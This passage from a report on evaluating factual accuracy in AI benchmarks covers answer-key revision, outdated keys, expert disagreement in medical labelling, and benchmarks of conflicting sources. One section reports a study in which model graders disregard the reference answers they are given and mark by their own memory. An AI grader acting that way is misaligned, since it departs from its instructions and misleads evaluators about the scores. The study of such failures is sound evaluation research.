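The Amazon team therefore treats each label as the best answer so far. If a fact-checking system disagrees with a label, it has to submit evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons recorded for the existing label and decides whether the label or the challenge is better supported. If the challenge succeeds, the auditor changes the label and its reasons before the team scores the systems. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9%. People seem to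 be much better at judging a specific dispute with the evidence in front of them than at labelling claims from scratch.

Revision by challenge is biased, however, because it starts only when a system disagrees with the key. Wrong labels that the systems agree with stay in place, so corrections will raise scores more often than they lower them. A developer also has good reason to challenge only the keys that lower its own model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, so it is better placed than its competitors to notice errors in them. Auditing a random sample of the questions that models got "right", as the medical study did, guards against some of this bias, especially if people do the checking.

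Once a key changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so readers need to know exactly what changed. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* is a good example. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI re-graded the stored answers, and five OpenAI models or settings gained a point. In the other, the problem itself contained an error. Epoch AI had to run the models again because their old answers were to a different question. It re-ran only models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain the point.

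Epoch AI also corrected a mistake in the wording of one of its public sample problems. Several models had been correctly answering the question as written. Epoch AI did not revise those scores, since the sample is only for illustration, but it gave the benchmark a new version number.

A useful version record would contain:

- the old and new wording of each changed question and its key, or at least an identifier if the questions are secret;
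- the reason for the change, the evidence, the date and the person who approved it;
- which models the evaluator re-graded or ran again, and which kept their old scores;
- any change to the grader or the test conditions. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, which could raise scores without any change to the key.

Anyone who quotes a score should also give the version. Without it, GPT-5.5's two Tier 4 results, 35% and 72.5%, would look like a huge advance in mathematics.

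### Do single-answer rules favour written English sources?

A key can be free of errors and still cover a narrow part of what people know. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, argue that SimpleQA's rules favour facts in written, mostly English, records over knowledge that is oral, local or contested. They examined all 4,326 questions and found that 117 of the 128 about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded. (Haas and colleagues counted 119, and kept only one of the examples they print.) Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4% of the benchmark concerns the Global South. Zahra and colleagues class 99% of the 15,401 source links as English, and almost half of the rest are Spanish Wikipedia pages about Colombian municipalities.

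Much of the rest of the audit depends on a rubric that the team wrote for the study, and this is less convincing. It gives each question 0 to 2 points on six features, such as whether only written archives could supply the answer, and higher totals mean a narrower question. There are several problems:

- Every question got 1 point for its reliance on English. The rubric defines this as "Primarily English; alternatives exist", but Zahra and colleagues summarise the result as showing that every question requires English-language sources, which would be 2 points.
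- Two people independently scored 52 questions and then discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was high for whether a question demands a single truth (0.94), but negative for individualist framing (−0.24) and for how a question treats the Global South (−0.40). A negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.
- Every question has at least 1 point, yet the reported averages for questions about the Global North and questions about no particular place are 0.83 and 0.66. The comparison may have left out the point for English.
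- The team wrote 50 questions of its own, on subjects such as oral traditions, and these averaged 0.64 points against 1.78 for SimpleQA. This shows that the rubric can tell the two sets apart, but the team designed both the rubric and the questions.

Zahra and colleagues also trace the Colombian questions to a single contributor. Haas and colleagues suspected something similar, but noted that OpenAI had not released information identifying the trainers.

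The counts of questions and links do not depend on the rubric, so the narrowness is real. The single-answer rule may not be the cause, however, because SimpleQA has other rules that could produce it. Its trainers wrote in English and had to link to web pages, and a second trainer had to find the same answer independently. These rules would favour well-documented, English-language facts even if a question could have several answers. Chinese SimpleQA, which researchers at Alibaba released in 2024, keeps the single-answer rule but asks its questions in Chinese. Zahra and colleagues themselves cite MSQA, a multilingual benchmark of the same type that draws on native sources.

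The single-answer rule excludes some subjects, as one of the Colombian questions shows. "In which year was the municipality of Sonsón, Antioquia, Colombia, founded?" has an official answer, but Zahra and colleagues object that the question leaves out the history of the place before the municipality existed. A municipality is a legal body, so its founding date is a proper answer to a question about it. An evaluator could write other single-answer questions about the earlier inhabitants wherever the evidence is good enough. But if communities give conflicting accounts of how a place began, no rewording will produce an indisputable answer, and the rule excludes the subject from the benchmark entirely.

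Requiring a web page lets a second person check the answer, but it excludes oral knowledge. A public recording of someone's testimony could also allow that check, at least for questions about what the tradition of the speaker's community holds.

Some benchmark makers deliberately restrict their sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a recall test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, so that each fact is likely to have appeared in the model's training data. This makes sense for measuring how well a model recalls what it was trained on. But a high score would be little help to a school in rural Colombia that is choosing an AI tutor and needs to find out whether the model gets the region's history right.

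## How should answers that change with time or place be scored?

The 2023 benchmark SelfAware includes a question about which country has the largest population, with China as the reference answer. India has since overtaken China, so an evaluator who uses the old key will mark the current answer wrong and the outdated one right. The second mistake is harder to catch because the model's answer matches the key.

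### How much of an old answer key is out of date?

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys for the time-dependent questions in five popular benchmarks with answers retrieved from the web.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-dependent questions with an outdated key, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
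| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

Outdated keys make up a much smaller share of all questions. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 18% of Natural Questions and 6% of TriviaQA have changeable answers. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that about 4% of all Natural Questions keys and 2% of TriviaQA keys were out of date, though this is rough because the teams identified changeable questions in different ways. These rates are close to the error rate OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, but outdated keys particularly hurt the scores of models with recent knowledge.

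Jiang and colleagues also tested eight models, most of them small. The old answer key marked an up-to-date reply wrong on 8% to 24% of the time-dependent questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The highest figure, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, is suspicious because it implies the model knew the new answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. The researchers had used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from web pages, which may have made its replies more likely to match them.

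Their figures also imply how often an outdated reply gained a point. Let $n$ be the share of replies that match only the new answer and $o$ the share that match only the old key. Replies that match both cancel out, so

$$n - o = \text{accuracy against current facts} - \text{accuracy against the key}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, $n$ was 14.4% and the difference was 2.7 points. Assuming both figures come from the same run, $o$ was about 11.8%, so almost as many replies wrongly gained a point as wrongly lost one.

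The calculation also casts doubt on BoolQ's 64%. BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, so when an answer has changed, nearly every reply should match either the old answer or the new one. But $n$ and $o$ add up to only 26%. Faulty retrieval probably inflated the 64%. In a manual check, about a tenth of the retrieved answers did not accurately reflect the evidence.

BoolQ can supply a background passage with each question. When the passage was included, Qwen2.5-7B's difference fell from 2.7 to −12.2 points, apparently because old passages led the model to give outdated answers. An evaluator could repair such a question by asking what the passage says, since the passage will not change.

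### A dated answer for the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins at most three variables with "or". With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

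OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly. Divided by $n$, the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the algorithm eventually beats $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result and its limits. (The blog is by two computer scientists, Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.) Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October with another refutation. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one.

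"Is the ETH open?" had the answer "yes" until October 2026 and "no" afterwards, so it needs a key with dates:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | On the date given, was the ETH an open problem? |
| Answer, 1999 to 25 October 2026 | Yes |
| Answer, from 26 October 2026 | No, because it is false |
| Evidence | OpenAI's proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean; Anthropic's separate proof |
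| Last checked | 28 November 2026: same answer, simpler proof available |
| Next check | November 2027 |
| Related entries to check | P versus NP; every answer that relies on the ETH |

Once a problem has been settled by a proof, the next check of its entry can wait a year because the proof stays valid. An entry for P versus NP, which is still open, needs a check every month or so because the answer "yes, it is open" could become false on any day.

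The refutation of the ETH changes some related entries but not others. The ETH implies that the obvious way to find $k$ mutually connected points in a network is close to the fastest possible. The refutation removes that reason for believing it, but as Computational Complexity points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. A key that calls the obvious method close to optimal should change to "unknown", not "false". The entry for the travelling salesman problem should keep its best known running time, since the new algorithm doesn't improve it.

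Some entries need a different answer for each of several periods. One example is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) reports that for nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that this number was between 4 and 7. Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 in 2018, and OpenAI raised it to 6 in 2026. The best possible answer was therefore "5, 6 or 7" from 2018 to 2026, and is now "6 or 7".

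A model without web access cannot know about a proof that appeared after its training. It can still avoid a false statement by replying, "The ETH was open when my training data ended." A grader with only "no" in the answer key would mark both this reply and "The ETH is open" wrong. An evaluator could record separately whether each reply is correct for the date it states and whether that date is recent enough for the user. The model's dated reply would then get credit for accuracy as of that date, but not for being up to date.

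### When to check an answer again

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". An evaluator could start from these classes when choosing review dates and set a different interval for each.

Llama 3.3 predicted the classes, which are not based on records of how often answers changed. On a sample of 240 questions, the majority view of three human annotators matched the model's label 76% of the time. Piryani and colleagues also judged that the pace of change depends on circumstances for 28% of the questions. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change every few hours during the Games and not at all between them.

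Experts can also misjudge how soon an answer will change. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, would take another 10 to 20 years to prove. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that it was one of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that the company published that night. An evaluator who checked answers only every January would have kept any that the release made outdated for about three months. Scheduled reviews therefore work best alongside a list of events that prompt an immediate check, such as an election, a new law or a large release of proofs.

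### Rewriting, removing and replacing questions

Stating the date in the question is often the easiest fix. One question in Natural Questions is which city will host the next Winter Olympics, and the reference answer is Beijing. Pletenev and colleagues listed the 2025 answer as Milan, but that was out of date in less than a year, because those Games took place in February 2026 and the next host is the French Alps. The question "Which city hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics?" would never have needed an update.

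Another remedy is to remove questions whose answers change, as SimpleQA tried to do. Pletenev and colleagues built a classifier to identify such questions. It outperformed the twelve general models they compared it with, but it made mistakes, such as treating the answer to "How many works has Stephen King written?" as permanent while King is still alive. A benchmark without such questions also cannot test whether a model's knowledge is current, which matters to someone asking about tax or benefits.

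A third approach is to keep adding new questions, or new answers to old ones, as FreshQA does. *HoH* (2025) automates this by comparing successive snapshots of Wikipedia and writing questions about what changed. The snapshots appear on a fixed schedule, which is too slow for subjects such as share prices. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator also has to run at least one older model on them to find out whether a rise in scores reflects better models.

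Some benchmarks are not worth repairing. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists reasons to retire one, including a high rate of labelling errors and assumptions that no longer hold. Researchers often keep using such benchmarks anyway. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024, according to Jiang and colleagues.

### Full Fact's test of one country with four sets of rules

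Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions whose answers vary with both time and place. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its first report on the project, the team put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies by hand, using benchmark answers and five criteria:

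- *Factuality*: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- *Transparency*: whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- *Consistency*: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
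- *Civic responsibility*: whether it handles democratically important questions with balance and avoids amplifying misinformation.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom even though England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

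Voter identification shows how such a reply can mislead. In May 2026, people voting in person for English councils had to show photo identification, but people voting for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments on the same day did not. At a UK general election, voters in all four nations need it. A human marker can notice when a reply omits these conditions, but a model grader with "photo identification" as its reference answer would probably accept the reply.

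Asking the same questions every day shows whether a chatbot is reliable or was lucky once. Ten weeks of daily questions would produce 1,540 replies per chatbot but cover only 22 questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about British public services, so checking every reply by hand would be impractical.

Timeliness and consistency can conflict. If someone asked a chatbot every day from September to November 2026 whether the ETH was open, its answer should have changed in late October. Evaluators should therefore measure consistency only over the period when the same reference answer is valid. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the project as publicly available and auditable, so outsiders should be able to check how it handles such changes.

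An average can also hide errors that affect only some places. In the UK, England charges many adults for prescriptions, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland do not. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so a chatbot that describes the English system to everyone is right for about 84% of people but wrong in three of the four nations. A separate score for each nation would show these errors.

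### How to mark a reply that asks for more detail

Suppose a user in the UK asked in April 2026, "Do I need photo ID to vote next month?" A good reply could ask where the user lived or set out the rule for each election. Exact match would give neither any credit. An evaluator could use a scale like this one:

| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct rule for each nation's elections | 1 |
| Asks where the user will vote, then answers correctly when told | 1 |
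| Gives the rule for English councils and states that it covers only those | 0.5 |
| "Yes, you need photo ID to vote in the UK" | 0 |

A model that asks for a missing time or place should earn full marks only if it then answers correctly, so the evaluator needs a script that supplies the detail. If asking alone earned a point, a model could score well by asking about everything. A vague request such as "Could you tell me more?" should not count, because it does not identify what the answer depends on. The test should also include questions that need no further detail, such as whether 91 is prime, and deduct marks for needless requests.

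Covering every case works well when there are only a few. A claim for benefits might depend on four yes-or-no details, and a reply that set out all $2^4 = 16$ combinations would be hard to use. The evaluator could then give more credit to a reply that asks which details apply. If the service cannot hold a conversation, as with a printed leaflet or a single automated email, a reply is useful only if it covers the main cases.

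### Graders that remember the old answer

Updating a reference answer helps only if the grader follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model graders by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. A *random swap* used a name or other item of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, while a *plausible swap* used a believable wrong answer generated by GPT-5. The graders then marked one reply that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Their task was to mark against the reference provided, so after a swap they should have accepted the false reply and rejected the true one.

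The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the graders lost after a swap. SciQ consists of science questions.

| Grader | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
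| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after the reference answers were randomly swapped. A grader that rejected every reply would have scored 50%, and one that relied only on memory would have scored 0%, so GPT-4o was not simply replacing the reference with its own answer. Across the graders, accuracy fell most on replies that matched the new reference, because graders often rejected them.

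The graders could follow the instructions. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer that the grader already treated as correct. It was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, probably because models have memorized stable facts more strongly.

Real updates should usually cause less trouble than random swaps, since the new answer is believable. The plausible swaps on FreshQA are closer to real updates, and most graders in the table lost less than two points on them. But a grader may treat a conjecture that stayed open for decades as a permanent fact. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that describes the ETH and two related conjectures as widely believed. AI had refuted all three by the end of October 2026. A grader trained before then will have learned from many similar texts,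 and might reject "the ETH is false" even when given the corrected key. The evaluator would then attribute the grader's error to the model being tested.

Better instructions help only partly. A firmer prompt cut GPT-4o's loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2, although the same prompt reduced the loss from plausible swaps. A grader that overrules the key can occasionally give credit to a correct reply when the reference answer is wrong, but the published key then no longer explains the score.

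GPT-5's results suggest that a newer grader may solve most of the problem. An evaluator can check this easily by giving the grader two replies after each change to the answer key, one with the new answer and one with the old. For the ETH, the grader should accept "it is false" and reject "it is still open". If it gets either wrong, a person should mark that question.

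## What should count as correct when experts or sources disagree?

A dated answer key works only if the evaluator can find out what was true on each date. On a disputed question, such as the one about the skin lesion, the experts or records the evaluator would normally consult contradict each other. An evaluator who copies one expert's answer into the key will mark some good replies wrong, and the resulting error in the scores is easy to calculate.

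### How disagreement limits a score

Suppose that 60% of dermatologists would diagnose eczema from a certain photograph and the other 40% would diagnose psoriasis. The evaluator asks one of them, chosen at random, for the reference answer. A model that answers "eczema" matches it 60% of the time, and no other answer does better. A second dermatologist from the same pool matches the first if both say eczema or both say psoriasis, which happens with probability

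$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

A coin toss between the two diagnoses matches the reference answer 50% of the time, so on a test made up of such photographs, a trained specialist would score two percentage points higher than a coin toss. If the experts split 95 to 5 instead, the specialist would score $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$.

Asking five experts and using the majority's answer helps less than one might hope when opinion is closely divided:

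| Split among experts | Source of the key | Most popular answer | Another expert | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | One expert | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 60/40 | Majority of five | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| 95/5 | One expert | 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 95/5 | Majority of five | 99.9% | 94.9% | 50% |

The first row also shows how a model can appear to outperform doctors. If it always gives the more popular diagnosis, it scores eight points higher than the average specialist, even if it has no knowledge of skin that the specialist lacks.

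Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use a similar coin-toss model. They assume that if three of five radiologists report a finding, another radiologist will report it 60% of the time. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled, using the majority label as the answer key and testing three other radiologists against it. On average, those three matched the key about 63% of the time when the five had split 3–2 and 95% of the time when the five were unanimous.

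The table gives the results for one task, spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

Google's model looks almost as good as a radiologist on the X-rays that divided the panel, but it is 26 points worse on the clear ones. Disagreement also obscured differences between models. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays where the panel split 3–2, but Gemini 3 did better on the unanimous ones.

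Some of the other evidence is weaker. In detecting enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 had an overall F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, close to the radiologists' (0.66 against 0.68), but it scored far lower than they did on X-rays with unanimous labels (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a couple of different answers could change the result a lot. Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, but they had no independent doctor to compare with the model, so they simulated one by drawing from the same doctors' labels used to make the answer key. This guaranteed the simulated doctor a perfect score wherever the doctors had agreed.

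They advise reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement whenever the experts themselves score low. They also recommend publishing the number of items at each level, the number of labels per item and the share of positive cases. For yes-or-no tasks, they would not judge a model by its overall score if that score is below 80%. This approach requires several labels per item, because evaluators can't measure expert agreement from a single label.

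However, unanimous cases are usually the easier ones, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can help with the cases where doctors most need help. To test that, the evaluator needs evidence the original experts lacked, such as a biopsy or the patient's later medical history.

### Votes, adjudicators and probabilities

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine expert opinions, but it needs several experts for every item (2,500 readings for the 500 X-rays). If the answer key gives only the winning label, readers can't tell a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. Publishing the votes solves this and requires no extra readings.

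*Adjudication* means that another expert, often a more senior one, decides the cases on which the first experts disagree. In the mammogram data, two doctors read each scan and a third opinion resolved their disagreements. If the third doctor is no better than the first two, the resulting key is the same as a majority vote of three, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. Adjudication takes fewer readings than a full vote, since the third doctor reads only the disputed scans. If doctors would split 60/40 on each case, the third doctor is needed for 48% of cases, and if they would split 95/5, for 9.5%.

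With the 60/40 split, this procedure puts the more popular diagnosis in the key 65% of the time. A senior adjudicator who would choose that diagnosis 90% of the time raises the figure to

$$0.6^2 + 0.48 \times 0.9 \approx 79\%,$$

but senior specialists are expensive and scarce. Elangovan and colleagues warn against treating the adjudicator's label as certain, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. They count it as one more expert's opinion. That seems too harsh if the adjudicator has seen new evidence or both sides' reasons, which was how the Amazon team's experts became so much more accurate at checking claims.

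A third approach keeps the experts' uncertainty in the answer key. Dermatologists often give a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they see, and evaluators used to merge several such lists into one top condition. Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead used the lists to estimate how probable each condition was. They generated many plausible sets of probabilities, scored the AI system against each set and averaged the results. They found that merging the lists into one condition had overestimated the system's performance.

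In a simplified version, the answer key for one photograph might be eczema 0.6, psoriasis 0.3 and ringworm 0.1, and a model would earn the probability of the condition it names. "Psoriasis" would then earn 0.3 points rather than nothing. No answer can earn more than 0.6, so the evaluator should publish the maximum next to the score.

This approach needs several lists per case and a statistical model whose assumptions affect the result. The probabilities measure what specialists believe, which may differ from how often such patients have eczema. For a judgement question, the evaluator may want to record the spread of opinion, but here it is only a substitute for a fact nobody has established.

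Evaluators also need to keep each expert's labels separate. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists by leaving one dermatologist out of the consensus at a time. Otherwise, each dermatologist would have been scored partly against their own diagnoses. There were 318 public cases with images that all three dermatologists had found usable, but the researchers had to reconstruct who had given which diagnosis and could do so for only 78. Those 78 cases were unusual, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists.

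### HealthBench: scoring only what doctors agree on

Doctors who would reply to a patient differently may still agree on some things any good reply should contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, uses only 34 criteria that at least two physicians validated. These cover, for example, when to refer someone to emergency care and when to ask for more information.

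Even when experts agree on a criterion, they can disagree about whether a reply meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so adding a third would have revealed more disagreement.

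Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on neither. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. For example, if physicians split on 20% of ordinary cases, they would split on about 39% of cases with these problems. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01). Some apparent disputes between doctors therefore arise because the answer depends on missing context, and the evaluator can reduce them by adding the missing details. Most of the disagreement would remain, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

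The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Physicians agreed with each other only 55% to 75% of the time, which makes the result less reassuring, because a poor grader can match a low rate of agreement more easily than a high one.

Limiting a rubric to agreed points also makes the test easier. Seven older models for which OpenAI published results scored 32% to 60% on the full HealthBench but 83% to 93% on the Consensus version. The agreed criteria leave out much of what distinguishes a very good reply from an adequate one.

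OpenAI's 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT, and more physician time went into each rubric. Three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated the rubrics over three phases. This should catch more one-sided criteria, but the final score doesn't show which criteria were hard to agree on. Publishing the physicians' initial votes would reveal those disagreements.

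### ElephantBench: keys with more than one accepted answer

When written sources conflict, an evaluator can put every well-supported answer in the key. Earlier benchmarks such as *WikiContradict* (2024), which has 253 questions, gave models contradictory passages to read. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, which tests whether a model can recall the conflicting accounts without documents.

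One set of questions was built from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. These pages were used because they often contain little-known facts. A model looked for pairs of pages that gave incompatible accounts of the same thing, and another model wrote questions about 4,127 of these conflicts. An automated agent then looked for independent support for each answer, and people reviewed the evidence, leaving 1,094 questions. For the question of what birth date was reported for Mother Teresa, the accepted answers are 26 and 27 August 1910.

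The prompt tells the model to give every value that it remembers from reputable sources. A reply counts as *complete* if it contains all the accepted answers, *partial* if it contains only some, and *failed* if it contains none or adds a wrong one. The best three of the 32 models did almost equally well:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
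| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |

These models would have scored about 97% on an ordinary benchmark that accepted either answer, because they nearly always gave at least one account. However, they often omitted the other. Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared in more documents. This is only a correlation, and the documents came from a public collection because developers rarely disclose their training data.

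A reply marked partial can still be as good as one marked complete. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist. With reasoning, it gave 1818 and mentioned only "occasional variations", so its mark fell from complete to partial. Historians accept 1818 based on a slaveholder's record, so the second reply answered the question of when he was born at least as well as the first.

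Pan and colleagues describe ElephantBench as a test of memory and acknowledge that an accepted answer may come from a source's error. Most of its questions are about what was "reported", and both dates for Mother Teresa were reported. But a developer who used the scores to train a model for factual accuracy would reward it for repeating such errors.

### ConflictScore: does the reply acknowledge the conflict?

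Many AI systems answer from documents that they retrieve, and a reply can be faithful to one document while ignoring another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this in three steps:

1. A model splits the reply into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. A program calculates two scores, both of which should be low. *ConflictScore-Count* is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. *ConflictScore-Ratio* is the average, over all claims, of
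$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting} + \text{contradicting documents}}.$$

Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list exceptions. The claim "Everyone should be vaccinated" would count as conflicted. The claim "Vaccination is recommended for most people, with exceptions such as severe allergies" would not, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

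With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling correctly identified whether a claim faced conflicting evidence in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. But it is slow, because the model has to compare every claim with every document. One run over those cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours.

Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 short reports each from documents that contradicted one another. In GPT-5.4 mini's reports, 51.3% of claims were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered this only to 50.2%, and Qwen3-32B's figure rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

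These results don't prove that the models ignored the instructions. If a report says that one study found a benefit and another found none, the program may split this into two claims and find documents that contradict each one. A careful, balanced report can therefore score badly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, "Opinions on this differ" can score perfectly without informing the reader. An evaluator should use ConflictScore alongside checks of accuracy and usefulness.

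The method also gives every document the same weight. When Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts in their first answers and let them try again, accuracy on a truthfulness test usually rose, by four points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, followed several authoritative-looking pages on its second try and answered that chewing gum was illegal. In a small trial, asking a model to judge the documents' trustworthiness beforehand raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

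### One question in twelve languages

The sources a model draws on can also depend on the user's language. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and analysed 75,896 replies. The table shows how often the replies named certain inventors.

| Inventor | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named in other languages |
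|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (movable type) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

Overall, asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds of that inventor being mentioned by 80% (95% confidence interval 33% to 143%), after adjusting for factors such as the length of the reply. However, only 4.6% of replies presented one inventor as the undisputed answer. That share was 11.2% when the question was simply who invented something, and 3.1% when the question named two candidates. It was highest for insulin, at 23.6%.

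Two AI models coded the replies. They agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who was named, but Guey and colleagues did not check a sample against human coders. The tested models nearly always answered in the language of the question, so the study cannot separate the effect of reading Russian from the effect of writing it.

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database, and found that none reliably acknowledged the dispute. Models may acknowledge disputes less often when the subject is less famous.

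The history of radio is the same whatever language someone asks in, so the reference answer should be the same. A question about "our government" is different, because the language may be a clue to the country. An evaluator can put each disputed question to a model in several languages and check whether the same candidates appear in its answers. Some disputes become easier to settle when the question is more precise. Alexander Popov demonstrated a radio receiver in 1895, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a patent on wireless telegraphy in 1896. People who agree on both dates can still disagree about which achievement counts as inventing the radio. The question "Who was the first to print with movable type, Bi Sheng or Johannes Gutenberg?" is much less open to dispute, because Bi Sheng worked four centuries earlier.

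### When listing both answers is a dodge

Whether a reply should list both answers depends on why the sources conflict. The table shows four cases from the published questions of *Blind Men and the Elephant*.

| Question | Answers in the key | Why the sources differ | A fairer reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Leo Tolstoy born? | 28 August and 9 September 1828 | Russia used a different calendar | Either date with its calendar, since both are the same day |
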